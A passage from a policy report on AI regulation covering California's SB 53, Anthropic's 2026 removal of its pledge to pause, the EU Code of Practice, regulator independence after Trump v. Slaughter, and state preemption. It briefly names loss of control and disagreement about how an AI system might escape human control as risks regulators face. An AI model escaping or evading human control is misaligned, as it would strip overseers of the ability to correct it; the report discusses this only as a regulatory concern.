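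A rule that only requires a firm to act on the hazards it finds is riskier, because the firm may stop looking for them. Coglianese and Lazer show this with a calculation that we can adapt to AI. Suppose a developer can study its model's hazards for $5 million. The study has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw whose repair earns the company $100 million, so the expected benefit is $10 million and the company does the study. Now suppose the law requires developers to fix every hazard they discover, and the study also has a 10% chance of revealing one that costs $200 million to fix and earns the company nothing. The study now has an expected net cost of $15 million, so the company has a financial reason not to do it.

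The law therefore also has to penalise developers for not studying the hazards. In this example, the expected penalty must exceed $15 million. If the state caught 30% of the developers that skipped the study, the fine would have to exceed $50 million, but the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

American food safety officials have struggled to judge the plans that companies write. Three years after fish processors had to start writing hazard plans, most still had plans that broke the FDA's rules. The agency visited each processor about once a year, and about half the time the production line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running. Meat plants had government inspectors on site continuously, but these inspectors could only check whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to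 review all their plants' plans. An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read, but it would need staff able to judge their quality.

### Should the law copy what companies already do?

Rules based on existing company practice are feasible, since at least one company has already done what they require. Managers are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. A developer knows things about its models that no official could put in a statute, such as which internal tools have access to the model weights.

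The law also makes existing practice harder to abandon. Before 2026, a developer in California could withdraw its framework whenever publishing it became inconvenient. Large developers now have to keep a framework and follow it.

How much the law improves safety depends on whose practice it copies. Suppose three developers run 40, 25 and 10 tests for dangerous capabilities on each new model. A law that requires 10 tests makes no developer run more, while a law that requires 25 makes the weakest developer run 15 more. Under either law, the developer running 40 might cut back, because it could describe a smaller number as full compliance. One expert who spoke to Wei and colleagues feared that industry would get "weak requirements baked into legally binding requirements".

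SB 53 makes it fairly easy for developers to promise little. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects, so a company could arguably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses any. The annual audits that the legislature removed wouldn't have solved this problem, because a company that promised very little and did it would have passed. The auditors would have checked whether developers complied with their own protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

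Vague requirements also make enforcement capture more likely. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors close to a firm can exploit ambiguous rules in its favour. In a 2001 version of their work, they describe management-based regulation as shifting policy discretion from the regulator to the firm. In AI, a company that writes the plan gains some of the influence it would otherwise have to seek through lobbying.

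The minimum could rise over time if someone were responsible for raising it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Nobody has a similar duty to review what a framework must contain.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic illustrated the weakness of self-written plans less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Its earlier policy had implied that it would stop training or deploying more capable models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it moved some of the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough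 to stop state-backed thieves, into the recommendations.

Anthropic's main reason was that risk depends on what every developer does. It argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one careful company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

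The company gave three other reasons in its announcement:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
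- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also report the argument that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration could have forced the company to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards. This closely resembles the problem in Coglianese and Lazer's calculation.

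The pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, but conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

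Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but thought breaking them openly was better than breaking them silently. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish risk reports every three to six months. They still worried that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies might copy the weaker pledge without the extra reporting.

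Anthropic's main argument is a better case for binding rules than for weaker promises. If pausing alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, the remedy is a rule that also applies to its competitors. Anthropic concludes in its new policy that third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less to obtain stronger regulation than this reasoning calls for.

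Smaller revisions can be easier to miss. Anthropic's public history of its policy includes an October 2024 review of its own compliance (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed and less accurate testing. In May 2025, the month it first applied a stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude more kinds of insider threat. Both changes may have been sensible, but the company relaxed each requirement at about the time it became difficult to meet.

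SB 53 would not have prevented the February revision. The law lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published both immediately. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. California can therefore enforce that framework, but the pledge to pause was in a different policy, which the company calls voluntary.

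Other leading developers have weakened similar pledges, so a legislature that wants companies to stop at a certain level of danger will have to put that duty in the statute.

### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

European law gives developers less freedom to set their own standard. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks (risks large enough to affect society as a whole), and the Code of Practice explains how they can do this. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to show compliance by other means. A company could therefore follow its own framework perfectly and still fail to comply with the Act if that framework promised almost nothing.

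The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which began in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups signed up to comment on it. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

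Model developers had more access than most participants, because the chairs held separate workshops with them. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the companies a privileged position. The chairs had good reason to consult developers separately, since developers knew which duties were technically possible and might have to reveal confidential details. But other participants couldn't challenge a company's claim that a duty was impossible if they didn't hear it.

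The most disputed change concerned fundamental rights. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft kept four risks on the compulsory list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It put discrimination and other threats to rights on a separate list that companies only had to consider. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest. Birhane and colleagues repeat the charge that the Code was "diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights were optional.

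That charge fits the third draft better than the final Code, which requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But only the four listed risks automatically get the full assessment. The Code also requires outside evaluation in many cases, which SB 53 does not. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the result wasn't simply what the industry wanted.

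On 1 August 2025 the Commission formally judged the final text of the Code adequate for showing compliance with the Act. It has essentially answered its critics by saying that independent experts wrote the Code in a process open to many kinds of participant. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that companies wrote the Code, but it doesn't explain why the compulsory list became shorter. The chairs may have concluded that developers could measure some risks much better than others, or they may have given way to pressure. To find out, an investigator would need the companies' written comments and a record of what they said in the workshops. A government that copies this process should publish both, with redactions for trade secrets.

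### Punishing what a report reveals

In any regime that relies on companies' reports, companies will report less if the state punishes them for what they report. But if the state never punishes them, the reports have little effect on a company that is willing to accept the danger.

American aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning on to other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

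NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned. A pilot who reports within 10 days can also avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA later discovers the violation in another way. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

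It works partly because it protects individuals who made honest mistakes. Leniency towards companies is more dangerous, as the Southwest Airlines case shows. Southwest disclosed its overdue inspections through a separate programme, designed to encourage honesty, that let companies avoid penalties if they reported a violation and corrected it. An FAA supervisor who was friendly to the airline used the programme to protect it, accepting the disclosure while Southwest went on flying some of the uninspected aircraft.

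An AI law could give individual engineers protection similar to a pilot's but offer companies only a reduced penalty, and only after they had contained the danger. The reduction must be large enough to make reporting worthwhile. If a company that hides an incident has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $10 million, hiding costs it $2 million on average. Reporting saves it money only if the penalty after reporting is below $2 million. The state can raise that limit by detecting more hidden incidents or punishing concealment more severely.

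SB 53 encourages companies to be candid by keeping their reports confidential rather than by treating them leniently. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments removed these internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements. Confidentiality may lead companies to write more frankly, and it withholds some details that would help attackers. But it also prevents researchers from checking the assessments, so the state has to be able to judge them itself.

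California only partly separates collecting incident reports from punishing companies. The attorney general doesn't receive the reports directly, but the law doesn't prevent the office from using them. A developer's lawyers will therefore probably treat each report as possible evidence against the company.

### Must regulation wait for evidence?

A legislature that wants to go beyond existing practice will hear that it doesn't yet have enough evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should rest on scientific understanding of the risks and of what each measure would achieve. A rule based on a mistaken idea of the danger can waste effort and leave the real danger unaddressed. They want governments to help produce the evidence rather than wait for it, for example by encouraging tests before release,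 requiring more disclosure, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting independent researchers.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can prevent regulation. Companies control much of the information about their models and fund much of the research, so the available evidence may understate the danger. Harms that are new or hard to measure also attract less study. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by insisting that the science wasn't settled. The paper therefore recommends that governments begin with rules that uncover evidence, and lists 15 aims for them.

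The two papers largely agree about disclosure, testing and incident reporting. These duties place a relatively small burden on companies, and they produce the information that legislators need to decide whether to do more. The papers' disagreement about rules that restrict what a company can build or release is harder to resolve. A government that imposes such a rule too early may hold back useful products for no benefit, but one that waits for proof that a model can cause a catastrophe may not get it until a catastrophe happens.

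California's 2025 expert report, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, counts simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as harm that has already occurred. The report points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. This argument is persuasive when the mechanism is well understood, as it is for nuclear weapons, but people still disagree about how an AI system might escape human control.

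Anthropic's experience suggests that waiting for certainty may not work even for risks that researchers can study in a laboratory. The company supported a large trial of whether its models helped people with practical biological work. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If the law requires safeguards only after danger is proven, developers also have a reason to delay producing evidence. A legislature could instead decide in advance what it will do if the evidence is still unclear on a certain date. For example, it might require stronger safeguards until a developer can show that they are unnecessary, which would give developers a reason to produce the evidence quickly.

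### Drafting the duty

At a minimum, a framework should state what the developer has decided, instead of just covering a list of topics. For each dangerous capability, the law could require the developer to name the test, the result that would cause concern, the safeguards it would then introduce, and what it would do if those safeguards weren't ready. A developer could still make weak choices, but it could no longer satisfy the law with a general description of its approach.

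Some requirements for the tests can be quite specific, such as the standards Paskov and colleagues suggest for sample sizes, statistical methods and evidence that a model hasn't seen the test during training. They describe one of Meta's safety tests as poorly designed because it checked whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests but did not account for how cheaply users could remove the model's safeguards. A law could require developers of open-weight models to test them with the safeguards removed. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards would soon hold back better tests, so the technical details belong in rules that an agency can update. The FDA puts such details in non-binding guidance, but Coglianese and Lazer note that firms may come to treat guidance as binding.

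Notice of a change to a safety framework would be more useful if it came before the change took effect. Under SB 53, a company could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish its justification at the end of the month. A better rule would require 30 days' notice before a company weakens its framework, with an exception for emergencies, and would let companies strengthen their safeguards immediately. It could also apply the old framework to any model whose safety tests had already begun, so that a company couldn't change the pass mark after seeing the result.

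Promises outside the legal framework are harder to deal with. If the law enforced every public safety commitment, Anthropic couldn't have treated its pledge to pause as purely voluntary, but it might never have made the pledge. A milder rule would require companies to label each public commitment as binding or non-binding. Customers and journalists would then know from the start how far they could rely on a promise.

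Liability for false statements matters most where outsiders can't check a claim. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk appears to cover voluntary policies and press statements as well as the documents the law requires. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Without such an exemption, companies would avoid publishing honest estimates that might turn out to be wrong.

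Courts have yet to decide whether a statement can be misleading because of what it leaves out. For example, a developer that ran five tests and published only the one it passed would have made no false statement. The law could settle the question by treating a statement as misleading if it omits known contrary results.

It should also require a company to make reasonable enquiries before it makes a statement. If the people who wrote OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack hadn't heard about the May warnings, they could claim to have acted in good faith. A duty to ask the relevant teams and record their answers would weaken that defence.

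## Protecting the enforcer from industry and from politicians

A duty to make reasonable enquiries restrains a developer only if someone is willing to sue when the developer ignores it. A company that wants to avoid a lawsuit can try to win over the enforcer's staff or appeal to the minister, governor or president who controls their jobs. Legal independence mainly blocks the second route, by giving the enforcer its own powers and making it harder for politicians to punish it for using them.

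### What a statute can protect

An agency with two goals has to trade one off against the other, usually in private. If a law tells officials to keep AI safe and also to help the domestic industry grow, an official who delays a dangerous model is failing at the second task. A mandate limited to safety avoids this, but it may not be enough if the agency sits inside a ministry with other aims. CAISSI, the US testing centre, belongs to the Department of Commerce. In March 2026 the department opened a National AI Center in San Francisco to help American companies export AI. By July it also wanted the center to connect those companies with federal agencies that might buy their products, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*. A bad test result from CAISSI could therefore damage a product that its parent department is helping to sell.

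A fixed term lets the head of an agency make unpopular decisions without worrying about losing the job. It helps if the term is longer than that of the politician who made the appointment, and if the law forbids reappointment, because the head then doesn't need to please a politician to stay in office. But a fixed term gives little protection if a politician can end it early. For most of the past century, American laws on independent agencies therefore allowed the president to dismiss their leaders only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty.

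Authority to publish matters because an agency's power can come from hiding evidence, a problem Laffont and Tirole identified. If the law requires the agency to publish its findings by a certain date, neither the agency nor a politician who supervises it can offer a company silence. An agency doesn't need much independence to publish test results routinely. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes crash test results even though it is part of the Department of Transportation and the president can dismiss its head at any time.

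An enforcer also needs authority to sue. Many federal agencies have to ask the Justice Department to represent them in court, which gives the president's lawyers a chance to refuse. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the attorney general can bring a case without asking the governor.

### Scoring independence on paper

In 2002 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi published an index of regulators' formal independence, meaning the independence the law gives them. He adapted it from research on central banks and applied it to European regulators of industries such as telecommunications and electricity. Its 21 items, in five groups, cover the agency's head, its management board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers.

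Each item scores between 0 and 1. On dismissal, for example, an agency scores 1 if nobody can dismiss its head, 0.67 if dismissal requires a reason unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law doesn't mention dismissal, and 0 if the person who appointed the head can dismiss them at will. Gilardi averages the items within each group and then averages the five groups.

The table applies seven of the main items to three bodies that work on AI. The scores are illustrative, because several are matters of judgement and the table takes a simple average of the seven instead of using Gilardi's groups.

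| Item | CAISSI | EU AI Office | California attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's term of office | 0 (no fixed term) | 0 (no fixed term) | 0.40 (four years) |
| Who chooses the head | 0 (the department) | 0.25 (the Commission) | 1 (voters) |
| Dismissal | 0 (at will) | 0.33 (no specific rule for this post) | 0.67 (impeachment or recall) |
| Does the law declare the body independent? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
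| Who can overturn its decisions, apart from a court | 0 (the department) | 0 (the Commission) | 1 (nobody) |
| Source of budget | 0 (government) | 0 (government) | 0 (government) |
| Power to regulate | 0 (advice and testing only) | 0.25 (shared) | 0.25 (shared) |
| **Average** | **0** | **0.12** | **0.47** |

The attorney general scores highest mainly because no other official can hire, fire or overrule the officeholder. Gilardi designed the index for appointed regulators, so it has no score for an election. Without that row, the attorney general's average falls to 0.39, which is still the highest.

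The AI Office's low score doesn't distinguish between pressure from the European Commission's leadership and pressure from national governments. The Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024 and placed it in the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, which also runs programmes to promote European AI. The office has little protection from the Commission's leadership because the enforcement powers belong to the Commission itself. But it is much better protected from a government that wants lenient treatment for its own AI company, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments.

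The index also covers very little about industry. It gives an agency full marks for being funded by fees from the companies it regulates, because the agency then doesn't need money from politicians, although it may come to depend on the companies instead. It also doesn't subtract anything for an attorney general's need to raise campaign money, possibly from AI investors. Elections can change enforcement even if the law stays the same. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026.

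### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI scores zero on every item, and its lack of protection showed in April 2026, when the Trump administration appointed Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House removed him because it realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. A government might reasonably worry about a director who had worked for one of the companies he would be testing, but the administration could have checked this before appointing him.

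Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over a week later and resigned in July. The administration didn't say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, NIST, became the centre's acting director as well (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and he still held the post in November.

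The centre was also losing influence. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that industry sources told the New York Times the administration had "sidelined" it. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The programme included Commerce as a named participant but left out the centre, which assesses the cybersecurity risks of AI models. In June the government had blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, lifted the restrictions, so a politician whose department also promotes AI exports decided to let the models return.

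The centre had published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it said little about its methods. Then it stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Outsiders now cannot tell whether the centre is finding problems. It may have had good reasons to stop, such as losing staff or finding vulnerabilities that attackers could use, but a government with security concerns can usually publish a summary.

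In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

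The move has reasonable arguments in its favour. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Being closer to the president could also bring the centre more money and attention, and it needs the attention because its test results are useless unless someone with the power to act on them reads them. Its omission from Gold Eagle suggests that distance had put it at a disadvantage.

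Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that this has happened, and regulatory capture requires influence from the industry, so White House control alone doesn't qualify. But that control makes capture easier, because a company that has won over the president's advisers no longer needs to persuade the testers. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy.

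Congress could reduce this danger by requiring CAISSI to send every completed evaluation to the relevant committees at the same time as to the White House. The centre would keep the president's attention, but no adviser could prevent Congress from learning of a bad result. CAISSI would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Hatheway argues for publicly supported research institutes at universities or non-profits, with their own computing resources, as a further check.

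### What the Supreme Court has left

Congress might instead want to create a new AI agency whose leaders the president can't easily dismiss, but it has had much less freedom to do so since June 2026. That month the Supreme Court held, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). President Trump had dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct, the grounds the statute required.

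In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the court had upheld the same restriction because it saw the FTC's work as mostly legislative and judicial. The new majority found that the FTC exercises executive power by making rules with the force of law, deciding cases in its own proceedings, and suing companies in federal court. If an AI regulator did any of these things, the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will.

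The Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress can protect officials of the Federal Reserve or of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, from removal. It also distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an office might hold without exercising executive power. Congress might therefore be able to protect the leaders of a body that tests AI models and publishes the results but can't punish anyone. It could try giving them that protection and leaving enforcement to another agency.

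Relying on that would be risky. Justice Sotomayor's dissent lists the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The board investigates chemical accidents and can't fine companies. The ruling might also affect ordinary staff. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was exceptionally broad and named no exception for civil service protections, though other precedents still support them.

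On the same day, the court treated the Federal Reserve differently, ruling that the administration had failed to let a Fed official argue her case when Trump dismissed her for cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). This ruling offers little protection to an AI regulator, because a right to a hearing is useful only if the law still requires a cause for dismissal.

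The majority gave a serious argument for presidential control. If an agency is free of the president, Congress may gain more influence over it, and voters no longer know whom to blame when it does badly. AI companies already spend heavily on congressional elections, so an agency that answered mainly to Congress wouldn't necessarily be safer from them. But voters can blame a president for suppressing a warning only if they find out about it, so the argument for making the president responsible also supports requiring the agency to publish.

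Congress can still limit an AI agency's mandate to safety, require Senate confirmation of its head, and set dates for publishing test results. When the court strikes down a restriction on removal, it usually leaves the rest of the statute in force. A president can dismiss a director who insists on following the statute and appoint one who does not. But the new director would then have to miss a published deadline, which journalists and courts would notice more easily than a quiet decision not to test a model.

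The ruling concerns federal officials, so it doesn't affect a state attorney general. This makes state enforcement more valuable to anyone who worries about presidential pressure, and it makes the dispute over preemption more important.

### Separating nuclear safety from nuclear promotion

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the conflicting jobs of encouraging private nuclear power and protecting the public from it. In 1965 the commission's experts estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill as many as 45,000 people. The commission didn't release that work until 1973. By then it was also facing public hearings at which some of its own experts said they doubted that the emergency cooling systems would work.

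Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave research and promotion to what later became the Department of Energy, and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The NRC had five members with staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for cause. It did well on most items in Gilardi's index, but its staff came largely from the old commission.

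Four years later, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission on the accident found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. It recommended replacing the NRC's five members with a single administrator whom the president could remove, because it thought the agency lacked leadership and clear responsibility. Carter kept the five-member structure but gave the chair more power.

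The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and American reactors have had a much better safety record since. It's hard to say how much of this came from the 1974 split, because the accident also frightened regulators and companies, and the industry set up its own inspection body in 1979. Separation probably removed a reason to neglect safety without changing the attitudes of the people who moved to the new agency.

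The NRC also gave way to a company long after the split, without any threat from a politician. In 2001 it wanted reactors that might have cracks to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio asked for more time, and the NRC let it run until mid-February 2002. Inspectors then found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money. The NRC's chairman disagreed and defended the decision on safety grounds.

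Separation can also produce the opposite problem. Supporters of nuclear power argue that a regulator responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap, clean electricity, so it becomes too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. After *Slaughter*, the other commissioners probably have no more protection from dismissal than he had.

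### Dividing the offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and inspected their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers in April 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service split into three. By October 2011, one office collected the money, one bureau handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety.

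This reform was weaker than the nuclear one. All three bodies stayed in the Interior Department, and the leasing and safety bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary. The national commission that investigated the spill wanted the safety agency's head to be technically qualified and serve a fixed term, but Congress didn't enact this.

The safety bureau issued stricter rules on well control in 2016. But that February the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the bureau still relied on investigation procedures from before the disaster. In 2019 the bureau relaxed parts of the well control rules. That may have been capture or simply the policy of a newly elected administration. Either way, dividing the service hadn't protected the safety rules from a department that also wanted more drilling.

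Accident records don't settle whether the division worked, because the worst accidents are so rare. If a disaster of this size had a 1 in 40 chance each year, there would be about a 67% chance of going sixteen years without one, even if the reform had achieved nothing. An AI regulator will face the same difficulty, so it's better to judge it by things that happen often, such as how many inspections it completes and how many staff warnings its managers overrule.

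### Why legal protection can fail

Researchers disagree about how much formal independence matters. In 2007 Martino Maggetti compared regulators in several Western European countries and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Older agencies and those in strong networks of European regulators tended to be more independent in practice. In 2013 Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found that stronger legal protection did make agencies more independent, judging by how their leaders left office.

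The two results are compatible if the law mainly prevents crude interference. Hanretty and Koop's measure would detect a politician forcing out an agency's head, which restrictions on removal are meant to stop. It would miss Davis-Besse, where the NRC's leaders kept their jobs and the agency gave the company what it wanted.

An AI regulator could give in to developers or politicians for reasons that its statute doesn't affect. Its staff may believe what developers tell them because they have no other source. They may avoid confronting a developer because they need its help with the next test. If politicians have attacked the agency before, its leaders may drop a case without being asked, and outsiders won't see it happen. Gilardi's index is therefore best for finding weaknesses in a draft law. Once the agency is working, its decisions are better evidence of its independence.

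Three records would help outsiders judge how independent the agency is in practice. The agency could publish every case in which its leaders rejected a staff recommendation to act, with the reason. It could log contacts from politicians and developers about open investigations. It could also publish how long each investigation took, so that researchers could see whether cases against well-connected companies tend to stall.

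### One enforcer or several?

A company that faces several enforcers has to win over all of them. If it has a 30% chance of persuading any one enforcer to ignore a violation, and three enforcers decide independently, the chance that all three ignore it is 2.7% (0.3³). The protection is weaker if the enforcers share a source of information. If the attorneys general of California and New York both relied on CAISSI's tests, for example, CAISSI would mislead both by staying silent about a violation.

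Having several enforcers also raises the risk of the opposite mistake, bringing an unjustified case. If each enforcer independently has a 10% chance of bringing one, a company's chance of facing at least one rises from 10% with a single enforcer to 27% with three. The company may also have to file similar reports in different formats. When something goes wrong, each enforcer can assume that another will deal with it. The shortage of experts also favors a single enforcer, because three agencies with four good engineers each may be less capable than one with twelve.

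Much of the industry's argument is about having different rules rather than different enforcers. At the December panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers asked, "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" Congress could address this concern by setting one national standard and letting state attorneys general enforce it, as it did with the federal law on children's privacy online, which lets both the FTC and state attorneys general sue. An AI law on this model would give developers only one set of duties to learn and keep enforcers whom the president can't dismiss.

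A company that also wants fewer enforcers would find this compromise less attractive, so a company's response to it would show whether its objection is really about inconsistent rules.

### Preemption since December 2025

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Since then the administration has tried other ways to stop state regulation, as Broadband Breakfast describes in coverage that includes *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

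| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a task force to sue states and makes those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds | Pressure on states, but no state law overridden |
| 12 February 2026 | The White House writes to a Utah legislator against a frontier AI bill | The bill dies in the state senate |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House proposes a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A request to Congress |
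| 14 May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act with a law based on giving notice | The state changes its law before any court has ruled on it |
| 1 July 2026 | The FTC seeks comment on a statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws | Still only a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | Two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Awaiting the new Congress |
| 19 November 2026 | One of them, Lori Trahan, proposes to let stricter state laws stand | Full text not yet public |

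The administration has had some success without changing the law. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and the bill went no further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House had no legal power over the bill. Fiefia, a Republican, later won a state senate seat by beating the incumbent with almost 70% of the primary vote, so the letter doesn't seem to have harmed him with Republican voters.

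Colorado rewrote its AI Act after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. The state may have done so to avoid losing in court, or because its own politicians had doubts about the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

The FTC's proposal shows how removal power and preemption can reinforce each other. Trump's dismissals had left the commission with two members, both Republicans. Two days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on it. EPIC argues that the FTC has no authority to override state law. A full commission with Democratic members might have reached the same result, but at least one member would probably have published a dissent.

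A statute would have much more effect than any of these steps. The original FRONTIER Act would bar new state disclosure, audit and reporting duties. It exempts general laws and protections for minors, but it could make it hard for a state to respond if the federal enforcer did nothing. Trahan's revision, called floor preemption, would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, so companies might still face different rules in different states.

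Floor preemption also requires someone to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal law. California might require faster incident reports than the federal law but accept less detail, and people could reasonably disagree about which is stricter. If Congress gave this decision to a federal agency, the president could dismiss an official who ruled in a state's favour. It would be safer to leave the decision to the courts, and to say in the statute that a state law stands unless a developer can't comply with both it and the federal law.

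## Paying and staffing the enforcer

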